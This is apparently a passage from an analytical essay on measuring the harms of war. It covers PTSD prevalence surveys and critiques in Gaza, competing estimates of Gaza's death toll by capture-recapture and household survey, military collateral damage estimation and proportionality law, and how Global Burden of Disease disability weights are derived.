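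The sample left out everyone under 40, because the first survey had been about chronic diseases, although half of Gaza's people are children. It also left out two of the five governorates, people without a valid phone number and anyone who had died before the last round. Brugger and colleagues reweighted the results by sex, age, governorate and refugee status to account for people who had dropped out, and the result hardly changed. But those details date from 2020, so the reweighting could not account for how the war affected the people the team did not reach. If those people fared worse, 67.2% is too low for adults over 40. The rate among younger people may be higher or lower. In a mid-2024 survey of adolescents, 43% had a high score on the same questionnaire.

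### Whether suffering in war is an illness

Even an exact percentage would not show whether the people counted are ill. In *The Impact of War and Atrocity on Civilian Populations* (1996), Derek Summerfield, a psychiatrist who worked with survivors of torture, calls "traumatisation" a "pseudo-condition" for the vast majority of survivors. He accepts that a minority develop a clear mental illness and need care, but he objects to programmes that treat whole populations as patients, such as those based on an estimate that 700,000 people in Bosnia and Croatia urgently needed treatment for severe psychic trauma.

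Summerfield argues that a checklist can record that someone sleeps badly and startles easily, but cannot separate distress from disorder. An aid agency sent him questionnaire results from Rwandans who had survived massacres at close range. Symptoms of PTSD were common among them, yet 57% felt that their future seemed good and 75% felt able to protect themselves or their family, answers that a count of PTSD symptoms leaves out. He also invokes the "category fallacy", the anthropologist and psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman's term for assuming that a symptom found in two societies means the same thing in both. One person may dismiss a recurring nightmare, another may take it to a clinic, and a third may value it as a message from an ancestor.

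The rest of Summerfield's argument is political. Armies and militias in Guatemala, Mozambique and Bosnia attacked clinics, schools, religious leaders and ways of life, and he thinks survivors are likely to experience the damage as social more than psychological. Counting individuals with symptoms reduces the destruction of a society to a number of patients, which makes counselling the obvious remedy and leaves out justice and the rebuilding of institutions. In a later version, *A critique of seven assumptions behind psychological trauma programmes in war-affected areas* (1999), he argues that Western agencies have the power to define the problem and do so from afar.

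A PTSD diagnosis can also become a condition for getting help. Summerfield reports that demobilised Croatian soldiers could not get a war pension without one. Their psychiatrists knew the men had no prospect of a job and faced a dilemma over whether to give the diagnosis. Any PTSD figures from those clinics would partly reflect the pension rules.

In *Are We All Post Traumatic Yet?*, Tanous, Hosny and Joseph (2025) trace PTSD's loss of political meaning to the origin of the diagnosis. In the 1960s and 1970s, American psychiatrists and veterans who opposed the Vietnam War used an earlier version of the concept to condemn the war itself. After PTSD entered the DSM in 1980, attention moved to individual veterans' symptoms and to compensation. In their review of nine articles on Arab refugees, they also question the yes-or-no threshold for diagnosis, because people in long wars move back and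 forth between coping and illness.

### Danger that has not passed

The word "post-traumatic" implies that the danger is over. The psychologists Gillian Eagle and Debra Kaminer developed the concept of continuous traumatic stress for places where the danger continues. Staying alert for months after a single attack may be a sign of a disorder, but during ongoing shelling the same alertness may keep a person alive. A symptom checklist gives the same score in both cases.

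*Death Anxiety and Trauma in Forcibly Displaced Children in the Gaza Strip* (Al-Hroub, 2026) argues that continuous traumatic stress describes Gaza's children better than PTSD does, since bombardment, displacement and blockade give them no safe period in which to recover. The argument is persuasive as a criticism of how researchers interpret scores, but less developed as a way of counting. Continuous traumatic stress is not a DSM diagnosis, and Al-Hroub uses the usual categories to convey the scale of the harm, reporting that 70% to 90% of the children meet criteria for PTSD or have significant symptoms of depression and anxiety. Dropping the PTSD category before there is another way to count would leave less evidence of what has happened to these children.

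War also harms people by making daily life harder. Miller and Rasmussen (2024), in *War exposure, daily stressors, and mental health 15 years on*, review the evidence for their 2010 model, in which armed conflict affects mental health directly, through violence and loss, and indirectly, through hunger, overcrowded shelter, isolation and family violence. They report that these daily stressors consistently explain at least as much of the variation in mental health as exposure to war does. One of the Afghan surveys had already found no significant link between traumatic events and PTSD symptoms, and its lead researcher suspected that poverty mattered more.

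To test the model, researchers check whether the link between war exposure and symptoms shrinks when they account for daily stressors. Among displaced people in Sri Lanka, the link disappeared, but in Kashmir, according to Sakeena and colleagues, daily stressors explained only a small part of it. The Sri Lankan study, *Effect of daily stressors and collective efficacy on post-traumatic stress symptoms*, warns that the two kinds of stress are hard to tell apart in a long conflict. The destruction of a home, for example, is an act of war that also causes daily hardship. People in distress may also report more hardship, which is a problem for surveys that question them only once. But Miller and Rasmussen cite newer studies that followed people over time or ran experiments.

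If symptoms come mainly from memories of violence, an aid agency should pay for therapy, but if they come mainly from hunger and crowding, food and housing may relieve them sooner. Miller and Rasmussen recommend combining the two. Frank Neuner objected that programmes aimed at social conditions had little evidence behind them, while trauma therapies had more. Miller and Rasmussen agree that evidence for the social programmes is limited, but answer that researchers should test them better.

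### What the critics have to explain

PTSD scores tend to rise with exposure to violence, which suggests that they are not only a product of Western questionnaires. In the surveys that Steel and colleagues analysed, reported torture was associated with about twice the odds of PTSD after adjustment for method. In Kashmir, people who had experienced or witnessed more kinds of traumatic event were more likely to have probable PTSD. The link was weaker in the 2016 model, in which populations with more exposure to war had 1.2 times the risk, a difference that could be due to chance. However, that model excluded samples of torture victims.

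PTSD also occurs well outside the societies that first defined it. *Exposure to self-reported traumatic events and probable PTSD in a national sample* notes that researchers have observed it in nearly all countries. Miller and Rasmussen agree with much of Summerfield's case, but say he and similar critics give too little recognition to the many people with severe trauma whose symptoms therapy can reduce.

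These replies refute the strongest version of the critique, that PTSD is little more than a Western invention. They are weaker against Summerfield's claim about most survivors, because ordinary distress would also increase with torture and loss. Deciding whether someone is ill requires an interview about how long the symptoms have lasted and what they prevent the person from doing. Counting PTSD is therefore easiest to justify when it is moderate or severe, and hardest when a person has only passed a cut-off on a checklist.

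### The vulnerability paradox

Dückers, Alisic and Brewin (2016), in *A vulnerability paradox in the cross-national prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder*, compared population studies from 24 countries that had all used the same diagnostic interview. As expected, PTSD was more common where more people had experienced trauma. Surprisingly, it was less common in countries that were more vulnerable to adversity, as measured by their social, economic and cultural conditions. Trauma exposure, vulnerability and their interaction explained about 75% of the variation in national PTSD rates.

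If the pattern is real, people in richer countries may be more likely to develop PTSD after a given trauma. Sceptics think the pattern is an artefact of the surveys. The data include a lifetime PTSD rate of 0.0% in Nigeria and 9.2% in Canada, and the Nigerian figure comes from a single survey. South Africans reported less exposure to trauma than the Dutch, although South Africa's road death rate is about seven times as high. The model's 75% fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only 16 countries had data on exposure, and a model with three terms can fit so few points closely by chance.

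*National characteristics associated with prevalence of depression and anxiety symptoms* lists several reasons why answers to the same interview may differ between countries even when people's health does not. Stigma may keep some people from admitting to symptoms, and others may carry on with daily life despite them. People in Western countries may also be more willing to say yes to the screening questions when their symptoms are mild.

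The artefact explanation is more plausible for the extreme figures than for the whole pattern, which nobody has fully explained. Whatever the explanation, a fund that allocated money for trauma care by measured PTSD rates would give Canada a share and Nigeria nothing.

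## Counting war deaths and estimating civilian harm

War kills some people directly, with bombs, bullets and falling buildings. Others die indirectly, from hunger, infection or the loss of dialysis, when they would have lived in peacetime. A direct death usually has a visible cause, but most indirect deaths look like ordinary ones. A man who dies of kidney failure during a siege might have died that year anyway. Researchers therefore estimate indirect deaths for a whole population by subtracting the deaths they would have expected without the war from the deaths that occurred.

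Estimates of the number of deaths in Gaza differ by tens of thousands, even though death is far easier to define than trauma. The estimates come from lists of bodies, household surveys, and capture-recapture, a statistical method that compares incomplete lists.

### The official list

Gaza's Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run administration, reported 49,090 violent deaths by 5 January 2025. Its total at the start of December 2026 was 74,808, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll from Israeli genocidal war rises to 74,808* (2026). In the first months of the war, the ministry counted only bodies that reached hospitals, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study* (2025). It later added an online survey.

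This kind of count becomes less complete as a war destroys the hospitals that produce it. *A demographic assessment of the impact of the war* (Schlüter, Masquelier and Jamaluddine, 2025) limits its study of Gaza's children to 2023, partly because the growing share of unidentified bodies suggested that later totals were missing more people. OCHA, the UN humanitarian office, notes in its *Reported impact snapshot* (2026) that the age and sex breakdowns include only people the ministry has fully identified, so they cover even fewer of the dead.

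Israel long rejected the Gaza health ministry's figures as Hamas propaganda. *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* (Camino Gonzalez, 2026) describes Israeli media reports from January 2026 that military officials accepted a toll of around 70,000, although an army spokesman said the figures were not official. The best evidence that the ministry does not inflate its count is that it publishes names and identity numbers, which outsiders can check. DW reported that researchers who compared the records with obituaries on social media found no invented names, but found many deaths missing from the records.

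### Capture-recapture by hand

Researchers can estimate how many names are missing from one list by comparing it with a second list. Suppose a town's hospital lists 60 people killed in a month, and a volunteer collects 50 obituaries for the same month. Thirty people are on both lists, so the two lists together name 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 people.

The hospital recorded 30 of the 50 people with obituaries, or 60%. If it recorded the same share of everyone who died, its 60 names are 60% of the total, which is therefore 100:

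estimated deaths = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

That leaves 20 people whom neither list includes. The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same place and period, and everyone on them was killed there.
- The analyst matches names correctly. Missing five of the 30 matches, perhaps because of spelling, would raise the estimate to 60 × 50 ÷ 25 = 120.
- Being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If families who take a body to hospital are also more likely to post an obituary, the overlap might be 40, and the estimate would fall to 75.
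- Everyone has a similar chance of being listed, or the analyst can adjust for the differences. People in a remote village that neither list reaches will be missing from the estimate too.

*Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges such problems. Two of its lists both drew on social media, and all of its lists may have missed outlying regions.

With three lists, analysts can model some of the dependence between them. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, compared the ministry's hospital lists, its online survey and social media obituaries. They fitted several models of how the lists might depend on one another and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury by 30 June 2024, with an uncertainty range from 55,298 to 78,525. Middle East Eye gives the official count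 for that date as 37,877, which is 41% below the estimate.

Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the estimate is not independent of its records. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. The ranges from plausible models together ran from about 47,000 to 88,000 deaths, all well above the official count.

*Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* (Jamaluddine, Jaffal and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that allows a more direct check of the ministry's list of identified dead. Nurses telephoned the families of refugee women who had been pregnant when the war began. Among the 10,928 women whose families they reached, 67 had died during pregnancy or soon after it. The ministry's list included 35 of them, or 52%. The full list held 28,185 names, about 44% of the deaths that the capture-recapture study estimated. With only 67 deaths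 in the smaller study, the difference between 52% and 44% could easily be chance.

### Asking households who has died

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, estimated deaths from a household survey instead of the ministry's records. In the week around New Year 2025, their interviewers visited 2,000 households. They asked one adult in each to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, the day before the war, and to say what had happened to each person. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently and 64 of other causes.

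Fighting kept the interviewers out of Northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled those areas. They also reweighted the answers because the sample had too many men and too many small households. The reweighting lowered the estimate of violent deaths from 85,200 to 75,200, with an uncertainty range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's official count was 34.7% below this estimate. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2% of the violent deaths, close to the ministry's 54.0%.

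The survey could not include households in which everyone had died, and the study of pregnant women suggests that this kind of gap can be large. The ministry's list included 2.2% of the women whom the nurses could not reach or whose families refused to answer, compared with 0.3% of those they reached. Spagat and colleagues also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

Other errors would make the estimate too high. Each violent death in the sample represents about 190 in Gaza, so a few mistakes can add hundreds of deaths to the estimate. One team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100. The researchers attribute the team's high count to the places it visited, which included heavily bombed areas and shelters that gave priority to bereaved families.

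In June 2026, the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin challenged the survey (Eyal, 2026, *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*). A death could be counted twice if, for example, a dead man's parents and his widow lived apart and both listed him. Spagat and colleagues had trained interviewers to exclude relatives from other households, and households in their sample averaged 4.9 people, compared with 5.5 in the population. This makes it unlikely that listing extra people was widespread, but households could still have done so for the dead in particular. However, about a third of the reported violent deaths would have to be false or duplicated to explain the whole gap between the survey and the official count.

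In *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll is deeply flawed*, Zlochin (2026) also objects that people have stretched the result to cover deaths it did not measure. He has a point, since the capture-recapture estimate exceeds the official count by about 26,400 in June 2024, and the survey exceeds it by about 26,100 in January 2025. Both gaps are uncertain by more than 10,000, but they fit better with the ministry missing a fixed number of early deaths than with a constant percentage undercount. Adding 26,000 to the December 2026 count gives about 101,000, while raising it by the survey's 53% gives nearly 115,000. Even the lower figure would be too high if the ministry has since added some of the deaths it missed.

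### Putting the uncertainty into the estimate

Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, treat the completeness of the official count as an unknown quantity. They divide reported deaths, *R*, by a reporting rate, *p*:

true deaths = *R* ÷ *p*

If *p* is below 1, the ministry missed deaths, and if it is above 1, the ministry inflated them. By the end of 2024, the UN had relayed reports of 45,541 deaths in Gaza. The true number is about 77,200 if *p* is 0.59 and about 43,400 if *p* is 1.05. The team drew many values of *p* from a probability distribution and did the same for the ages and sexes of the dead, so the uncertainty carries through to their final estimates of life expectancy.

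Their central estimate was 78,318 deaths by 31 December 2024, according to Middle East Eye. A total of reported deaths contains no information about how many went unreported, so the team had to set the distribution of *p* in advance, drawing on earlier studies that included the capture-recapture analysis. Their estimate therefore should not count as a third confirmation of the undercount. The method is most useful for showing how much a result depends on such an assumption.

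### Indirect deaths depend on the baseline

Capture-recapture estimates of traumatic injury exclude people who died of hunger, disease or lack of medical care, but the household survey included them. It estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues subtracted the 7,716 they would have expected in peacetime, based on US Census Bureau projections. After rounding, this left 8,540 excess deaths, or about one for every nine violent deaths.

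*Counting the dead in Gaza* (2024), a letter to the *Lancet* by Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, gave a far higher estimate. It applied a ratio of four indirect deaths to each direct one and suggested that the war could cause up to 186,000 deaths in all. Spagat and colleagues consider such a ratio incompatible with their data and cite other wars in which violence caused most of the deaths. In Kosovo, a register classed only 281 of 13,517 deaths as indirect, and in Yemen combat accounted for about two-thirds of excess deaths between 2015 and 2019. But the letter also covered deaths in the months and years after the fighting, which a survey in January 2025 could not capture. Famine reached Gaza City that August, and Spagat and colleagues think the ratio of non-violent to violent deaths has probably risen since their survey.

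The expected number of deaths, or baseline, has a modest effect on the estimate for Gaza. A baseline 20% higher would reduce the excess by about 18%, to 7,000. In a longer war with less violence, the baseline can determine the result. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo caused 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007, most of them from disease and malnutrition. Its last survey found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people a month, 0.7 more than the baseline it used, which was the sub-Saharan African average of 1.5.

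Researchers at Canada's Human Security Report Project objected that the Congo had been poorer and less healthy than the average African country before the war. With a baseline of 2.0, the excess in the last survey falls by more than two-thirds, to 0.2, although the number of people who died is the same. The higher baseline may be more realistic, but it treats deaths from earlier misrule and poverty as normal.

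Researchers can take a baseline from the recent past instead. For the 2014 war in Gaza, *The mortality in Gaza in July—September 2014* (Vaktskjold, Yaghi and colleagues, 2016) compared deaths from causes other than war injuries with those in the same three months of 2013. This accounts for the season and local conditions, but an unusual baseline year would distort the comparison.

Even a complete death toll omits much of the harm to survivors. Schlüter and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2023 the war had killed the fathers of about 15,100 children in Gaza and the mothers of about 9,900. The ministry's lists of deaths also leave out stillbirths. Among the pregnant women with known outcomes, the stillbirth rate was 10.3 per 1,000 births, up from 6.0 before the war.

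### What a commander estimates before a strike

Armed forces also estimate civilian harm before they attack, and they count much less than researchers do afterwards. The US military published its method in a 2012 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. Staff first identify the target and check whether civilian buildings lie within the range of the weapon's effects. If any do, they look for a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another angle of attack that would spare those buildings. They estimate casualties only at the method's fifth and most detailed level.

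That estimate multiplies the area affected by the expected population density and by the share of those people the weapon would harm. Suppose a bomb would affect 400 square metres of an apartment block that holds three people per 100 square metres at night and one during the day. If the bomb would harm half of them, the estimate is 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 casualties at night and 2 during the day. A commander can lower the estimate by waiting until morning. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, a more senior officer must decide.

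The instruction lists things the method does not account for, including secondary explosions, malfunctioning weapons, and people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passing drivers. The method also has no term for mental harm or for deaths from later loss of medical care, water or power. Waiting until morning to strike therefore lowers the casualty estimate even if the explosion terrifies just as many people. The instruction does place hospitals, schools and refugee camps on a no-strike list, so some indirect harm affects decisions without being counted in the estimate.

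The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* tells commanders to consider some indirect deaths, such as those of civilians who would die very soon after an attack on a power plant because a connected hospital lost electricity. It does not require them to consider more remote harms, partly because these are hard to predict. Under this guidance, commanders would not have to consider most of the excess deaths in Congo.

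### Whether mental harm belongs in proportionality

These estimates are tied to the legal rule of proportionality. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty does not define whether "injury" includes psychological injury, though another article protects the "physical or mental health" of people in an enemy's power. The difference in wording can be read either way. The drafters might have mentioned mental harm in the proportionality rule if they had meant to include it, or written "physical injury" if they had meant to exclude it.

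The *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts set out how the law applies to cyber warfare, falls between these readings. It does not count stress and fear as collateral damage when assessing proportionality, but its definition of an attack treats severe mental suffering as equivalent to injury.

Eliav Lieblich, a legal scholar, argues in *Beyond Life and Limb* (2014) that the law has no good reason in principle to disregard incidental mental harm. In *The Proportionality Rule and Mental Harm in War*, Sarah Knuckey and her co-authors use psychological research to argue that commanders can foresee serious mental harm and should include it in proportionality assessments.

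Critics answer that mental harm is too vague for a rule that soldiers must apply under pressure. Almost everyone near an explosion is frightened, and if fright counted, few attacks in a city would be lawful. Surveys of distress in war zones partly support this objection, because a small change in the cut-off can reclassify much of a population. But the objection is a better argument for a high threshold than for excluding mental harm altogether. A rule limited to lasting, disabling disorders would leave out ordinary fear, just as the existing rule leaves out inconvenience.

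An estimate of disorders would not need to identify who will develop them, just as a casualty estimate does not identify which residents of an apartment block will die. The main difficulty is estimating how much one attack adds, because disorders often follow repeated exposure, while the law applies to each attack separately. Suppose each of 500 strikes raises the risk of a lasting disorder by 0.01 percentage points among the same 20,000 people. Each strike adds two cases, few enough for a planner to ignore, but the campaign adds 1,000. Estimating harm for the whole campaign would capture this total, but it would not establish whether a particular strike is lawful.

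Including mental harm would also require a judgment about how much it matters. Physical injuries require the same judgment, because the proportionality rule does not specify how many amputations or cases of post-traumatic stress disorder are as serious as one death.

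## How severity weights are set

Burden-of-disease researchers must decide how serious an injury is compared with death, because a total in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) requires a disability weight for every condition. A small panel of health experts set the weights for the 1996 version of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). Since the 2010 edition, researchers have calculated them from surveys of the public. Some weights changed by a factor of three or more, enough to reverse the ranking of health programmes.

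### Ten experts in Geneva

The 1996 panel had ten members and valued 483 health states, according to Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*. Its members met in Geneva and discussed 22 "indicator" conditions until they agreed on a weight for each, then placed the remaining conditions by comparing them with those 22, according to *Disability Weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The resulting weights included 0.223 for angina, 0.619 for major depression and 0.895 for quadriplegia, as Üstün, Rehm and colleagues (1999) report in *Multiple-informant Ranking of Disabling Effects*.

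For the indicator conditions, the panel used a technique called the person trade-off, in which respondents imagine that they are choosing between groups of people on behalf of a health service. Each member answered two questions about each condition. For blindness, they were:

- Life extension: how many blind people would have to gain a year of life for this to be as good as an extra year for 1,000 healthy people?
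- Cure: how many blind people would have to get their sight back for a year for this to be as good as an extra year of life for 1,000 healthy people?

If the answers are *n*₁ for life extension and *n*₂ for cure, each gives a disability weight:

weight from life extension = 1 − 1,000 ÷ *n*₁

weight from cure = 1,000 ÷ *n*₂

Someone who answers 2,000 to both questions gets a weight of 0.5 each time. A year of life for 2,000 blind people is then worth the same as a year for 1,000 sighted people, so blindness removes half the value of a year, and curing it for a year restores that half. Panel members whose answers gave two different weights had to revise them until the weights matched.

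### The objection to matching answers

Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected in *The value of DALY life* that many people have good reasons to give answers that don't match. A panel member might think that blind and sighted people have an equal claim to another year of life, so she answers 1,000 to the life-extension question, which implies a weight of 0. She might also think that restoring sight is very valuable and answer 2,000 to the cure question, which implies a weight of 0.5.

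To keep her view about equal claims, she would have to say that no number of cures could ever be as good as extending 1,000 healthy lives. To keep her view about cures, she would have to say that a blind person's year is worth half of a sighted person's. If she compromises on a weight of 0.2, her answers become 1,250 and 5,000, and she believes neither of them. Arnesen and Nord concluded that the weights were artefacts of forced compromise and that the procedure pushed participants into devaluing disabled people's lives. (The next section takes up what this does to decisions about disabled patients.)

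*The value of DALY life* had little evidence on how participants experienced the method, only a survey of 11 people who had attended a training workshop in Rotterdam in 1998. In a letter responding to the paper, Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, who had run the workshop, complained that nobody had surveyed them. They also argued that a disability weight expresses how severe a condition is, not what a person's life is worth. In their view, the real discrimination would be to give disability no weight, because preventing or curing it would then bring no measurable benefit.

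This is a good argument for having weights, but it does not justify how the panel obtained them. Essink-Bot and colleagues themselves accepted that the two questions were different and need not give the same value, so the objection about matching answers still holds. It also makes it less reassuring that nine other groups of experts produced weights that, on average, correlated well with Geneva's, because groups that follow the same procedure can share its errors.

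### Asking the public who is healthier

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) describes the method that replaced the panel. Between 2009 and 2011, the researchers surveyed 13,902 adults from households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 volunteers on a website. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier. The descriptions used everyday language and usually left out the name of the disease. In the household surveys, each description had at most 35 words, and each respondent judged 15 randomly chosen pairs.

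The team turned 379,492 of these choices into a scale with a probit regression. This gives every health state a score, *s*, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people will choose one state as the healthier:

P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(*s*_A − *s*_B)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The gap is 0 if respondents split evenly between A and B, 0.5 if 69% choose A, and 1 if 84% choose A.

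The gap between two states' scores depends on how consistently people agree that one is worse, which is not quite the same as how much worse they think it is. Nearly everyone would say that a person with one bad tooth is healthier than a person with two, although the difference is slight. Fitting all the comparisons together reduces this problem, because each state's score must also be consistent with how people compare it to many others.

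The scores show which states are worse than others, but not how any of them compares with death. To make that comparison, about 4,000 of the web respondents answered a further type of question, described in Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. They were told that one health programme had prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and that another had prevented a larger number, between 1,500 and 10,000, from getting a condition that lasts for life but isn't fatal. They then chose the programme they thought had produced the greater overall health benefit. If respondents split evenly when the larger number is 5,000, the condition has a weight of 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2.

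This is close to the old cure question, but it is about prevention instead of cure. There is no longer a life-extension question, so two answers no longer have to match. Salomon and colleagues used the programme question for 30 states, then fitted a curve that converted the scores of all 220 states into weights between 0 and 1.

The whole scale therefore depends on those 30 states and on volunteers in a web survey, 93% of whom had higher education. No household respondent in any of the five countries compared a disability with death. The question also compared 1,000 deaths with no more than 10,000 cases, which is far too few for the mildest conditions. A weight below 0.05, which 58 of the 220 states received, means that more than 20,000 cases would balance 1,000 deaths.

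### Blindness falls from 0.60 to 0.195

The earlier weights in this table come from the World Health Organization's 2004 update, which kept most of the weights from the 1990s.

| Condition | Earlier weight | GBD 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Amputated fingers | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

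Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programmes. An eye programme would avert 1,000 years of blindness, and an emergency programme 300 years of life lost, or 300 DALYs. With the earlier weight for blindness, the eye programme averts 1,000 × 0.60 = 600 DALYs and ranks first. With the newer weight, it averts 1,000 × 0.195 = 195 DALYs and ranks second, even though both programmes have the same effects on patients as before.

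The two programmes tie when blindness has a weight of 0.30. Salomon and colleagues report an uncertainty range of 0.132 to 0.272 for that weight, so the emergency programme would rank higher anywhere within it. The range mainly reflects sampling error, which comes from who happened to answer. It does not account for whether a different question would have been better, although the choice of question affected this decision far more than sampling error could.

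The researchers changed the respondents, the question and the thing they were measuring all at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the fall. Salomon and colleagues suggest that part of it came from asking about health instead of wider welfare. The pattern in the table fits this explanation, since people may think of someone in pain or having seizures as ill, and a blind or infertile person as healthy but unlucky.

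Blindness now had a lower weight than severe acute neck pain (0.221). Konrad Pesudovs and Hugh Taylor, two of the study's co-authors, led a campaign to have the weight for blindness reassessed, according to MedicalSearch's *Disability weighting a pain in the neck for the blind*.

Some other surprising weights may reflect what the descriptions left out. The 1996 panel had given paraplegia 0.725. In 2010, a treated spinal cord injury below the neck received 0.047, less than severe tooth loss at 0.072. The description did not mention incontinence, which Haagsma and colleagues added when they repeated the survey in Europe. Salomon and colleagues suggest that profound hearing loss, at 0.031, might have scored so low because its description omitted problems such as anxiety or depression. A short description makes the task manageable for people with little schooling, but any consequence it omits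 is unlikely to affect the weight.

### Repeating the survey

In 2013, Haagsma and colleagues asked 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden the same kinds of question. The paired comparisons gave consistent results. Each country's scores correlated with the pooled scores at between 0.94 and 0.98. When respondents saw the same pair again at the end of the survey, about three-quarters gave the same answer, compared with the half expected from guessing.

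The question about death worked badly. Raising the number of people spared a disabling condition from 1,500 to 10,000 should have persuaded many more respondents to choose that programme, but it raised the share who did by only 12 percentage points among the least educated and 19 among the most educated. The answers also varied little between mild and severe conditions. The team therefore did not use them and instead fitted its scores to the GBD 2010 weights. As a result, the European study supports the ordering of conditions but cannot independently confirm that blindness is about a fifth as bad as death.

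Salomon (2015) combined the European answers with the earlier ones to produce weights for the GBD's 2013 edition. By 2020, as von der Lippe and colleagues note, the GBD's weights drew on more than 60,000 respondents. A sample that large is reassuring about the comparisons between conditions, but most respondents contributed nothing to the comparison with death.

High correlations between countries have the same limitation. *Disability Weights* gives the example of Indonesians who think the worst disabilities are 10% as bad as death and Peruvians who think they are 90% as bad. If both groups rank the conditions in the same order and with the same relative spacing, their scores will correlate perfectly. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries would trade disability against death in the same way.

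Even the ordering was less consistent in poorer places. Bangladesh had the noisiest answers in the 2010 study, with a correlation of 0.75 with the pooled results. For *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) used the GBD team's training and software to interview 677 people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. The resulting weights explained only 44% of the variation in the GBD's (a correlation of about 0.66). An untreated broken forearm received 0.488, roughly ten times its GBD weight, and an untreated leg amputation received 0.504, compared with 0.164 in the GBD. Severe intellectual disability received the lowest weight.

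Neethling and colleagues conclude that residents valued mobility above cognitive ability, which would make sense where people depend on physical work and transport is poor. But residents also gave blindness a lower weight than moderate loss of vision, which suggests confusion. The same residents answered time trade-off questions, in which they chose between ten years with a condition and fewer years without it. That method gave untreated leg amputation a weight of 0.052, about a tenth of its weight from paired comparisons. The results of the two methods differed so much that the team, like the one in Europe, had to use the GBD's scale.

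The Cape Town results are therefore better evidence that the method is fragile than that 0.488 is the right weight for a broken arm. The difference could still affect a local budget, because Lavender Hill's weight for blindness, 0.361, would put the eye programme back in first place with 361 DALYs.

### Patients, professionals and the public

Salomon and colleagues set out arguments for and against each group of possible judges. Health professionals know many conditions and can compare them, but when they judge one condition they may unwittingly include others that often accompany it. Patients know their own condition best but usually know little about others. The main argument for asking the public is democratic, since the public's views should count when a weight guides public policy.

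The choice of whom to ask matters because patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the public does, although *Review of disability weight studies* notes that some researchers dispute this. A sighted person asked to imagine blindness may think of the first frightening weeks and overlook how much a person can learn to do without sight. Someone who has been blind for years knows this, but may also have lowered their expectations. Ratings from people who have adapted can leave out the effort of adapting, which makes prevention seem less valuable than it is.

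Patients' views would not always lower the weights. *Asymmetries of Poverty* argues that the designers of the older DALY undervalued neglected tropical diseases by deliberately avoiding the patient's perspective. The weights could not reflect how much worse a disease may be for someone living in poverty.

It is hard to base severity weights on patients' own judgments alone. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) used reports from 29,770 injured people who had filled in the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. To turn such answers into a single number, researchers usually apply values from a survey of the general public, so other people decide how much the problems patients report should count.

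Evidence on whether professionals and the public agree is mixed. In Zimbabwe, health professionals' ranking of the 22 indicator conditions had a correlation of 0.91 with the GBD ranking but only 0.34 with the Zimbabwean public's. This suggests that the 1996 weights reflected a view that professionals shared across countries. Üstün and colleagues, however, found that among 241 health professionals, policymakers, disabled people and carers in 14 countries, rankings differed significantly between countries for 13 of 17 conditions, but between types of informant for only five.

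Studies that differ in several of these choices can get very different weights. Among the 22 sets of weights that Haagsma and colleagues reviewed in 2014, the weight for severe depression ranged from 0.147 in an Estonian study to 0.83 in a Dutch one. The Dutch figure was for depression with psychotic symptoms, so the gap is partly due to the panels judging different conditions.

### Health, welfare and wellbeing

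The people who set a weight must also decide what kind of loss it measures. *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* explains that the 2010 researchers tried to separate health from welfare because welfare depends heavily on where a person lives. The same symptom may cause few problems in one society and bring severe stigma in another. Salomon and colleagues expected people to agree more about health than about welfare, which would justify using a single set of weights worldwide.

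A narrower question may well produce more agreement, partly because it excludes consequences that matter to the people affected. Infertility is the clearest example. A clinic that prevented 1,000 years of infertility would avert 180 DALYs under the earlier weight and about 10 under the newer one. Both figures could be defensible, the first as a measure of lost welfare and the second as a measure of lost health, but a ministry that sees only the total will not know which loss it is minimising.

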